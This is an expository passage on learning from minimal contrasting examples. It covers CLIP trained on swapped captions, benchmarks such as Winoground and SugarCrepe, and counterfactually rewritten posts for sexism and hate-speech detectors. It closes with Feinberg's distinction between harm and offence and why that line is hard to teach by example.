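A classifier, by contrast, has to predict the label, so its loss goes up when it accepts a non-example. The contrastive loss uses labels to decide which texts to push apart. Winston's program also depended on the label. If it had treated the scene with the unsupported top as another arch, it would have learned that arches don't need support.

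EdgeLM puts locally contrasting examples in the prompt instead of the training set. The labels are still only words, but the model reads them before it answers and isn't trained to reproduce the examples. Its weights stay the same, so the examples can affect only the answers to prompts that include them.

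## Image and caption models trained on one-word changes

PairCFR's contrastive loss compares texts with one another. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses a similar loss to match pictures with captions. Researchers have also trained CLIP on edited captions, and these experiments show more directly than those on film reviews what a model learns when every edit changes the label.

### How CLIP scores a match

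CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the score s for a picture and a caption is the cosine similarity of the two lists. In training, the model receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and has to pair them up. For picture j, the loss is

−log [ e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ e^(s_jk/τ) ],

where s_jj is its score with its own caption, τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns during training, and the sum covers all N captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption across the pictures.

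Suppose the text network ignores word order, so that "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get the same score with any picture. The loss can still be close to zero if the other captions in the batch are about kitchens and buses, because the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right picture.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much word order matters when models match pictures with captions. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets, or cut the pictures into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still performed almost as well as before.

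### The lightbulb and the plants

Ordinary matching tests can't reveal this weakness, so Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built *Winoground*, a set of 400 items in which two captions contain the same words in a different order. One item has a picture for "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and another for "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Only one of the models they tried matched these pictures and captions correctly, by a margin of 0.00013.

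Each item has four scores, which we can split into an average m, a preference p for the first caption, a preference q for the first picture, and a bonus e for the correct pairings:

| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| First caption | m + p + q + e | m + p − q − e |
| Second caption | m − p + q − e | m − p − q + e |

A model picks the right caption for both pictures only if e is greater than |p|, and the right picture for both captions only if e is greater than |q|. With random scores, each happens a quarter of the time. Both happen together a sixth of the time, because the two correct pairings must score higher than the two wrong ones, which is true in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

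| | Right captions | Right pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

CLIP's low score on pictures suggests that it often picks the same picture for both captions. When the two pictures came from the same photo series, it never matched both captions to the right pictures.

### Training against swapped captions

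As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues put a false caption beside each true one. The false caption, which researchers call a hard negative, is a near miss for the picture. A program creates it by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts of the true caption. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes a caption in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks.

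The batch now has N pictures and 2N captions. If the text network ignores word order, the swapped caption scores the same as the true one, so the fraction in the loss can't exceed a half and the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The network has to use word order to get a lower loss. The researchers also added very similar pictures to each batch, along with their true and false captions.

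They trained CLIP further in this way on captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and called the result NegCLIP. They tested it on their own benchmark, ARO.

| The model has to recognise | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object does what to the other, or where it is | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Which property belongs to which object | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| The right word order in COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
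| The right word order in Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP did about as well as CLIP on ordinary tasks such as classifying pictures. But the benchmark's false captions were created by reordering words, much like those in the training data, so NegCLIP's gains on the benchmark could partly reflect familiarity with this kind of edit.

### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

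A more basic problem with such benchmarks is that some false captions can be rejected without seeing the picture, such as one that says grass is eating a horse. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two programs that read only the text, one rating its plausibility and the other its grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models by picking the caption it rated higher. The way people or programs make an edit can give away the answer, as with the crowd workers' habit of adding "no".

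Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions for their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. People then removed any that still fitted the picture, since a change such as "child" to "girl" can leave a caption true. For each item the researchers kept whose true caption was more plausible, they kept another whose false caption was more plausible by about the same amount. They balanced grammar in the same way. After this, neither text-only program could do better than guessing.

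On SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues found only limited improvements from training on hard negatives. In a later comparison, *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports 78.6% for CLIP and 83.4% for NegCLIP, a gain of about five points, compared with 9 to 40 points on ARO. Some of the SugarCrepe gain may come from NegCLIP's training on COCO-style data rather than from the false captions, because SugarCrepe's pictures and true captions come from COCO.

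### Captions changed without changing the meaning

All these tests use edits that make a caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added "hard positives", which are label-preserving edits of the true caption. They made two kinds:

| | True caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | cutting board next to pan | cutting board far from pan | cutting board near pan |
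| Swap | the crouched cat and the open door | the open cat and the crouched door | the open door and the crouched cat |

To pass the new test, a model has to score both true captions above the false one. The old test requires only the original caption to score above the false one. The table gives the percentage of items passed on each test. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives and on longer descriptions that a language model wrote.

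| Model | Replacements, old | Replacements, new | Swaps, old | Swaps, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Kamath and colleagues, both kinds | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

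CLIP's score falls by 14.9 points on replacements, and DAC-LLM's falls by 38.7. Across the seven earlier models trained on hard negatives, the average fall is 24.4 points on replacements and 12.5 on swaps. A fall alone proves little, because the new test is stricter and even random guessing scores 16.7 points lower on it. NegCLIP still outscores CLIP on the new test. DAC-LLM's result is more worrying, because its lead over CLIP on replacements shrinks from 26 points to two.

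The direction of the mistakes is better evidence. DAC-LLM scored the original caption above the false one but the reworded caption below it in 38.7% of items, and the reverse happened in only 1.4%. CLIP's inconsistencies were more evenly divided, at about 15% and 8%. On average, DAC-LLM scored the reworded true captions slightly lower than the false ones.

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every slightly edited caption is false. The loss always penalises a high score for such a caption, so the model in effect learns that small edits make a caption false. It can satisfy the loss this way without learning which edits change the meaning. Ordinary paraphrases don't correct this, because they differ from the original in many places. One earlier model was trained on both paraphrases and hard negatives, and on reworded captions it did hardly better than the version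 trained without paraphrases and worse than CLIP.

The researchers call the resulting fault oversensitivity, and measure it by how often a false caption ranks between the two true ones. By this measure, training on hard negatives made CLIP worse in 10 of 14 comparisons. The evidence is thin for their claim that the fault also spreads from one kind of edit to another. Models trained on replacements made this mistake on 23.2% of swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, and models trained on swaps made it less often on replacements than CLIP did.

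The test has its own weakness, because a model could reject many of its false replacements as odd English. They come from VL-CheckList, one of the benchmarks that Hsieh and colleagues had criticised, and include "man enclosing beach" for a man walking on a beach. The odd wording may inflate scores on the old test, but it can't explain why a model would rank "man strolling on beach" below such a caption.

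### Training on both kinds of edit

Kamath and colleagues then had a language model, LLaMA-2, write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions. They trained CLIP on the original captions, the hard positives and an equal number of hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised the score on the new test from 55.7% to 58.0% for replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swaps. The false caption scored between the two true ones in 16.9% of replacements, down from 21.0%. However, the score on the old replacement test fell by five points.

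Training on hard positives alone produced the opposite fault. The model learned that small edits never matter, so it did worse on both new tests than the model trained on both kinds of edit.

The benefit was also narrow, because training on one perturbation type helped most with that type, as Joshi and He found for sentence pairs. A model trained on both kinds of label, but only with swaps, scored 61.9% on swaps and 51.6% on replacements. With only replacements, it scored 55.6% on swaps and 59.0% on replacements. A model may therefore need label-preserving edits of every type it will have to handle. People still score about 40 points higher than the best of these models.

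### Encoders and chatbots in 2026

*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls NegCLIP's method seminal and notes that many methods still centre on hard negatives. Search systems still need models that, like CLIP, process pictures and captions separately, so that they can store the results in advance.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 such models on pairs whose pictures also differ minimally. In Winoground, the two captions match closely, but the pictures come from separate searches of a photo library. In CompoSET, an image generator changes one thing in a scene, such as turning a red tin blue, and on average 8% of the pixels change. The table gives the share of items for which the models matched all the pictures and captions correctly, except for SugarCrepe, where they chose between two captions.

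| Model | SugarCrepe | Winoground | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.6% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| NegCLIP | 83.4% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| DreamLIP, trained on detailed captions | 81.5% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M, the best of the 22 on CompoSET | 84.3% | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Delisle and Perona say that training on hard negatives in text doesn't transfer to edited pictures, because NegCLIP scored below a CLIP model with 7.8%. But that CLIP model divides pictures into finer patches and was trained on different data. NegCLIP gained 2.6 points over the model it started from, though it still scored far below chance.

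The 22 models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the items where the edit introduced a new colour, but 21 of them passed at most 5.8% of the items where it swapped the colours of two objects. Delisle and Perona infer that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. Splitting the scores into p, q and e suggests another possibility. When two pictures are nearly identical, the bonus e shrinks but the preference p for one caption may not, so a model could slightly favour the right pairing every time and still fail every item.

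Chatbots that read the picture and the text together can do better. On 200 of the items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all the pairings right 42.5% of the time, compared with 13.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores aren't directly comparable with the others because the chatbots answered four separate questions per item, and a guesser would get all four right one time in 16. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026.

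Some test questions can still be answered without looking at the picture. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, used templates to write questions with one right and two wrong answers. Some ask how a part relates to a whole, with wrong answers such as the pants wearing the man. Six models answered 66% to 95% of 500 such questions correctly when shown a plain grey image. Other test builders now check for this problem. *Auto-Comp* (2026) uses a language model without access to the pictures, and *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how predictable the true and false captions are to a language model.

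Chodavarapu also trained three older chatbots on these questions and tested them on spatial questions from an independent benchmark, CV-Bench. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All types except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

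LLaVA-NeXT learned something general about space from training only on questions whose answer was left or right. This training raised its accuracy on above and below from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all spatial questions. But the gains mostly did not carry over to true-or-false statements about spatial relations, where spatial training raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by only three points and did not improve the accuracy of the other two models.

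It is also unclear how much the wrong answers contributed. On Chodavarapu's own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.5% before training, 51.3% after training on the right answers alone, and 51.5% when the loss also compared them with the wrong ones. Neither gain over the untrained model was statistically significant. LLaVA-NeXT's much larger gain on CV-Bench may therefore come more from practice with spatial questions than from the contrast between right and wrong answers.

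## Detectors of sexism and hate speech trained on rewritten posts

Social media platforms use detectors to find sexist and hateful posts, but these often flag posts just for mentioning a group of people. In many collections of training data, a word like "gay" is far more common in abusive posts than in harmless ones, so a detector can score well by treating the word as a sign of abuse. It will then flag posts in which people mention their own identity or complain about abuse. Researchers have trained detectors on rewritten posts so that the detectors rely less on accidental clues, but some kinds of rewriting have made this mistake more common.

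### Rewriting in one direction and in both

For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues collected tweets and took statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism. They removed the phrase "call me sexist, but" from the tweets that contained it, because a pilot study showed that it led people to judge whatever followed as sexist. Five crowd workers labelled each text, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them thought so.

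Workers then removed the sexism from these texts with as few changes as possible. For example, the claim that women are usually "not as smart as men" stops being sexist if a worker deletes "not" or replaces "smart" with "tall". The workers wrote 2,247 new versions of 1,303 texts for 20 cents each, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that other workers still judged sexist. Nobody rewrote harmless texts to make them sexist, so every rewrite is labeled "not sexist".

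In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected rewrites that turned hateful posts into non-hateful ones and the reverse. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote posts to fool a hate speech classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. From the second round on, half of the roughly 10,000 entries per round were rewrites. These had to be realistic, clearly fit the new label and vary as much as possible, and annotators had to change only what these goals required. In one example, a post that called immigrants the opposite of hard work became a post about the writer's brother. The new version is still rude, but it doesn't count as hate under the researchers' definition because it doesn't target a group characteristic such as religion or ethnic origin.

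### Changing the target or the attack

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, divided these rewrites into two kinds. A construct-driven edit, such as replacing "immigrants" with "my brother", changes the words tied to the concept, which they took to be gender words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. A construct-agnostic edit makes some other change, such as adding a negation or replacing "smart" with "tall".

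The researchers used word lists to sort the rewrites, and the lists sorted 89 of 100 checked pairs correctly. One rewrite can include several kinds of change.

| Words changed | Sexism rewrites | Hate speech rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gender words | 79% | 21% |
| Identity terms and slurs | 15% | 23% |
| Positive or negative words | 18% | 55% |
| Negations | 10% | 16% |
| Hedges | 1% | 13% |

By this definition, changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants" is construct-agnostic, although hatred is surely part of hate speech. In practice, the construct-driven edits change whom a post is about, while most of the construct-agnostic edits change the writer's attitude toward the people it is about.

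Sen and colleagues replaced some of the original training posts with rewrites, keeping the training set the same size. They measured macro F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On posts from other sources, BERT's score rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On posts from the same source as the training data, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. In another experiment with smaller shares of rewrites, construct-driven edits generalised best for sexism, and an even mix of the two kinds of edit did so for hate speech.

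Sen and colleagues also looked at which words a linear classifier relied on. After training on rewrites, its most important words included more gender words and more slurs for particular groups. The researchers counted this as progress because they had defined such words as core features of sexism and hate speech. Samory and colleagues had seen a similar change in their classifier. The name of a television host lost its influence, the weight of "man" as a sign of sexism rose from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women" entered the top five.

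A gender word is probably not a robust feature, though, because it appears in many harmless posts as well as most sexist ones. A detector that relies on it more heavily can find more sexism and still be further from the correct boundary between sexist and harmless posts.

### Harmless posts that mention a group

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test that can detect this problem. It has 3,728 short statements in 29 groups, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Each harmless statement is a minimal change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The researchers chose the groups after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They left out humour and other cases without a clear label. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

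The table shows how often two BERT detectors and Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw, correctly accepted harmless statements.

| Harmless statement | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing, with no group mentioned | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two…") | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
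| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Criticism of a hateful remark that quotes it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |

These detectors usually did not flag swearing, but they often flagged friendly mentions of minorities. A fourth system, SiftNinja, flagged none of the neutral mentions or praise, but it also failed to flag 92% of plain statements of hatred.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether training on rewrites makes such mistakes more common. They trained BERT and logistic regression, a linear classifier based on word counts. For hate speech, about half of the training posts were rewrites. For sexism, half were original sexist posts, a quarter were original non-sexist posts and a quarter were non-sexist rewrites. They trained the comparison detectors only on original posts.

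One test used posts from other sources that contained the critical words. The sexism detectors got 2,224 posts with gender words, and the hate speech detectors got 1,490 posts with identity terms. The other test was HateCheck, from which the sexism detectors got only the 509 statements about women. In each table cell, the first number is for training without rewrites and the second is for training with them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a detector flags.

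| Detector and test | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Share of sexist or hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT, posts | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, logistic regression, posts | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| Hate speech, BERT, posts | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression, posts | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
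| Sexism, BERT, HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, logistic regression, HateCheck | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |
| Hate speech, BERT, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression, HateCheck | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |

F1 rose in all eight comparisons, but the false positive rate rose in seven. Both rose partly because the detectors flagged more posts. Of the posts with gender words, the BERT sexism detector flagged about 27% when trained without rewrites and 53% when trained with them. The gap between the shares of sexist and non-sexist posts that it flagged also grew from 20 points to 30, so it got better at telling them apart. On HateCheck, the gap was 11 points without rewrites and 10 with them. The detector flagged more of both the sexist and the non-sexist statements about women, and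 its F1 rose only because most of the statements in the test are sexist.

The gain in F1 could also disappear on a real platform if a smaller share of posts there are sexist. About half of the posts in the test with gender words are sexist. Suppose instead that 50 of every 1,000 such posts are sexist and the error rates stay the same. Trained without rewrites, the BERT detector would catch 18 of the 50 and wrongly flag 152 other posts. Trained with rewrites, it would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 350, which would lower macro F1 from 0.53 to 0.46.

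The BERT hate speech detector was the exception. On HateCheck, training with rewrites raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.88 and cut its false positive rate from 0.24 to 0.08. Many of the mistakes it stopped making were on statements of affection, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues point out that more than half of the hate speech rewrites change positive or negative words, which could have trained BERT not to label warm remarks about minorities as hateful.

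Another possible reason is that the rewrites came from Vidgen and colleagues, whose annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses in detectors, many of which HateCheck also tests. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the two collections may therefore not be fully independent, and they found 21 entries that matched HateCheck statements except for capitalization and punctuation. On posts from an unrelated source, the same BERT detector's false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

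### How "women" becomes the offence

Suppose a post is sexist only if it mentions women and belittles them. A detector trained on one sexist post could learn any of four rules: flag everything, flag any mention of women, flag anything belittling, or flag only posts that do both. One pair in Sen and colleagues' 2021 study replaces "females" with "AI" in a remark that females should not commentate on sport. The new post is still belittling but not sexist, which rules out flagging everything and flagging anything belittling, but the detector could still flag every mention of women.

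To rule that out, an editor has to keep the women in the post and remove the insult. In Winston's arch lesson, each requirement needed its own near miss, and the same is true here. Most of the sexism rewrites changed gender words, so they mainly taught detectors that those words matter. (In Joshi and He's terms, the edits were incomplete.)

A real detector is also trained on original posts that mention women harmlessly, which are evidence against the wrong rule. But Sen and colleagues replaced half of the original non-sexist posts with rewrites, so their detector was trained on fewer of these harmless posts.

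To compare the two kinds of edit, the researchers trained more detectors on data in which only 20% of the posts were rewrites. On HateCheck, construct-driven edits led to the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing the two kinds lowered the rate without reducing F1. The table shows the exact false positive rates they report for a test on posts from the same source as the training data, again limited to posts with gender words or identity terms.

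| Rewrites in training | Sexism, BERT | Sexism, logistic regression | Hate speech, BERT | Hate speech, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 20%, construct-driven | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 20%, construct-agnostic | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20%, both kinds equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Original mix (25% for sexism, about 50% for hate speech) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

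The hate speech test has only 40 harmless posts, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.08 is two or three posts. The sexism test has 385 harmless posts, and the increase with construct-driven edits is clearer there, especially for logistic regression.

Construct-agnostic edits alone did even better than the mix in three of the four columns, but that doesn't make them the best choice in general. A detector trained only on pairs that keep the target and change the attack could learn to flag any attack, including an insult to the writer's brother. A test on posts with gender words or identity terms would mostly fail to reveal that mistake. Mixing the two kinds of edit covers both requirements, the target and the attack.

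### Rewrites by people and by language models

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared the human rewrites with rewrites by three language models: Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to edit sentences; Flan-T5, an open model from Google; and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on posts from several other sources and on HateCheck. Human rewrites gave the best average F1 for hate speech, while a mix of human and machine rewrites did best for sexism. ChatGPT's rewrites were nearly as useful as the human ones, and those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were much less useful.

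The main problem was again that many rewrites did not change the label. The researchers had assumed that every machine rewrite did, and then checked 100 rewrites from each model for each concept. The label stayed the same in 57% of the sexism rewrites and 70% of the hate speech rewrites. ChatGPT failed in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech, which means that the other two models averaged about 79% and 84%. For instance, Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are more willing to take risks than women to say that they are less willing, which replaces one stereotype with another.

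Sen and colleagues attribute these failures to edits that were too small. For sexism, however, Flan-T5 changed about as many words per post as people did (2.6 compared with 2.4), while ChatGPT changed nearly 12. Flan-T5 therefore often made the wrong edits rather than too few.

More accurate labels alone wouldn't solve the problem with identity terms. When an editor made a post hateful by adding such a term, the new label was easier for RoBERTa to learn. The researchers warn that such edits strengthen the link between the term and hatred and could lead to more false positives. They scored the detectors only by macro F1, so their comparison can't show whether human or machine rewrites cause more false positives.

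They also asked ChatGPT to label the test posts, with a few examples in the prompt. It often beat the trained detectors but did much worse on a sexism dataset published after ChatGPT's release, so it may have seen the older test posts during training.

Two of the researchers labelled each machine rewrite without seeing the original, and they didn't always agree. Their agreement was 0.76 for hate speech and 0.67 for sexism, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

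## Why the line between harm and offence is hard to teach by example

The two researchers who checked the machine-written posts could settle their disagreements about hate speech by discussion. Philosophers and judges have argued for much longer about the related boundary between harm and offence. This boundary matters in law because many liberals accept bans on harmful behaviour but are more reluctant to ban behaviour that only offends.

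### Feinberg's distinction

In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1988) argued that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal ban, and he treated this reason as separate from preventing harm.

In Feinberg's sense, a person harms someone by setting back their interests and violating their rights in doing so. People have an interest in anything they have a stake in, such as their health or savings. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, quote his example of a broken arm, which harms its owner because it can't do what they need it to. In an essay on interests, Feinberg writes that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that people suffer harm in the usual legal sense only when a person invades their interests.

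Offence is a disliked state of mind that someone wrongfully causes in another person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reproduces Feinberg's list of such states, which includes disgust, irritation, anxiety, embarrassment, shame, boredom and some kinds of anger and fear. Simester and von Hirsch, however, read him as excluding anxiety. In Feinberg's words, these states pass, "leaving us as whole and undamaged as we were before".

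Pomona College's course notes *Feinberg on Offense* point out that everyone finds something offensive, so a simple ban on offence would let the state regulate almost everything. Feinberg therefore weighs how strong and widespread the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct and whether the person could do it elsewhere.

On these definitions, harm and offence both require a wrong. Harm also requires a setback to someone's interests, while offence requires an affront, meaning a disliked state of mind. The table shows how the definitions apply to some cases. The insult, the bus, the shirt and the tie come from Simester and von Hirsch.

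| Case | Wrong | Setback | Affront | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racist insult makes its target ill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harm and offence |
| A clerk skims savings from a customer who never finds out | Yes | Yes | No | Harm |
| A couple have sex on a bus in front of other passengers | Yes | No | Yes | Offence |
| A thief takes a worthless shirt that its owner has forgotten | Yes | No | No | Neither |
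| An applicant loses a job to a better candidate and resents it | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| A stranger's bright orange tie annoys a passer-by | No | No | Yes | Neither |

If a learner could see these three facts, three cases would be enough to teach both concepts. A learner who assumes that each concept is a list of requirements drawn from the three facts starts with eight possible lists. The skimmed savings are a harm without an affront, so harm can't require an affront, and four lists remain. The couple on the bus do no harm, which rules out the two lists that don't require a setback. The lost job isn't harm either, which rules out the list that requires only a setback and leaves the one that requires both a wrong and a setback. If the teacher also says which of the three cases are offences, the same reasoning shows that offence requires a wrong and an affront.

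The rules are therefore no more complicated than Winston's rule for an arch. The line is hard to teach by example because people often can't see whether the three facts hold, or don't agree that they do.

### Speech that may both harm and offend

Wright (2024), in *Harm and Offense Today*, argues that offence sometimes causes harm and sometimes doesn't. An insult to the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, at his moral best, would be offensive but would not harm him. A polite betrayal could harm someone deeply, although none of the words are offensive.

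Courts don't always separate harm from offence. In 2022, a Virginia court reasoned that spitting on someone inflicts bodily harm because it involves physical contact and is deeply offensive. Under California law, a person suing for assault must show that they expected a "harmful or offensive" touch and that they were harmed. Wright suggests that "harm" may exclude offence in the first requirement but include it in the second.

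He finds the distinction most doubtful in schools. In 2006, a federal appeals court considered a student's T-shirt that called homosexuality shameful. The majority focused on possible injuries to other students, such as damage to their health and education, rather than on whether the message was offensive. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision as moot. In a 2022 case about racist posts aimed at Black classmates, students reported missing school, getting lower grades and losing sleep. Some of these students were not direct targets.

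Simester and von Hirsch accept that offensive conduct can lead to harm in several ways. Victims of racism may become ill or lose confidence in their place in society. Racist speech can persuade others to take a group's members less seriously, which reduces their opportunities. Even the couple on the bus may contribute to harm, because passengers who expect such scenes may stop taking the bus and lose a useful option. But Simester and von Hirsch reject the legal scholar Louis Schwartz's claim that the passengers' shock is itself psychological harm, because an upset passenger is unlikely to lose any ability to think or judge.

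The experts also disagree about particular cases. Feinberg held that one quiet, unobserved step onto another person's land sets back the owner's interest. Simester and von Hirsch think it violates the owner's right but does no harm. For offence, they require a reason why conduct such as wearing an orange tie wrongs anyone, whereas Feinberg would count even an unreasonable affront if it were intense and nearly universal. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a Rutgers dissertation, had already defined offensive conduct by its lack of consideration or respect rather than the distress it causes.

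In 1973, Feinberg himself wrote that all offences are harms, though trivial ones. By the 1980s, he no longer counted an offended state as a harm in itself, so his label for the couple on the bus would have changed. These authors had all studied the definitions closely, so clearer instructions to annotators would probably not remove such disagreements.

The boundary can also move after people have drawn it. Simester and von Hirsch object that Feinberg's test could justify a ban on begging if enough people came to find begging sufficiently irritating. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) argues that regulating offence can make people more inclined to take offence. If he is right, a public list of offensive examples could change how people judge the next case.

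### Trying to write a minimal pair

A minimal pair for this boundary would need one item that only harms and a near copy that only offends. The first has a setback without an affront and the second has the reverse, so they always differ in two of the three facts, and changing a single fact can't turn one into the other.

Suppose an office worker tells a colleague, "Your accent is ridiculous." To make this harmful, an editor might add "so I've told the manager to keep you off the phones". The colleague may now lose work, but the insult is still there, so the new remark both harms and offends. If the editor then removes the insult, the remark becomes "I've told the manager to keep you off the phones", which shares no words with the original.

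The longer remark also differs from the original in its length, its report of an action and its mention of a manager, and a learner could mistake any of these differences for the boundary. A classifier trained on many such edits might learn to treat even justified complaints to managers as harmful.

The editor can't guarantee that the new label is correct either. The remark sets back the colleague's interests only if the manager listens and the colleague wanted to answer the phones, and neither fact is in the sentence. The same words can also need different labels in different situations. "We don't want your sort here" may cause only offence when a passing stranger says it, but it also causes harm when a landlord says it while turning down a tenant.

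A classifier that is given only the words must give the same answer whether a sentence harms the person who hears it or only offends them. If 70% of the people who hear a sentence are harmed by it, the classifier can't be right about that sentence more than 70% of the time, however many examples it was trained on. Winston's program likewise couldn't have told stone arches from wooden ones, because its input didn't include the material.

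Legal examples can also depend on circumstances beyond the words or act itself. In 1942, the US Supreme Court defined "fighting words" as words that injure by being spoken or tend to provoke an immediate breach of the peace. Wright points out that an insult carries no real risk of a fight if its target is a committed pacifist or is standing behind a chain-link fence. Simester and von Hirsch compare nudity on a public bus with nudity on a nudist beach. Some people may find both equally upsetting, but only nudity on the bus breaks the convention that protects people from unwanted exposure to others' private lives.

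### Hate speech and merely offensive tweets

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to teach a classifier a similar boundary. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. This definition depends on the target and the speaker's intention, while Feinberg's definition of harm depends on a setback to someone's interests, so an insult can count as hate speech without harming its target.

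The researchers used a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms, collected 85.4 million of their tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 containing a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Workers had to consider the context rather than rely on particular words. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets.

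| Label | Majority chose it | All workers chose it | Unanimous share of majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Offensive only | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement overall, but this figure mostly reflects the common labels. At least one worker disagreed on about three in four of the tweets that a majority called hate speech. A classifier trained on the majority label can't distinguish these disputed tweets from the unanimous ones.

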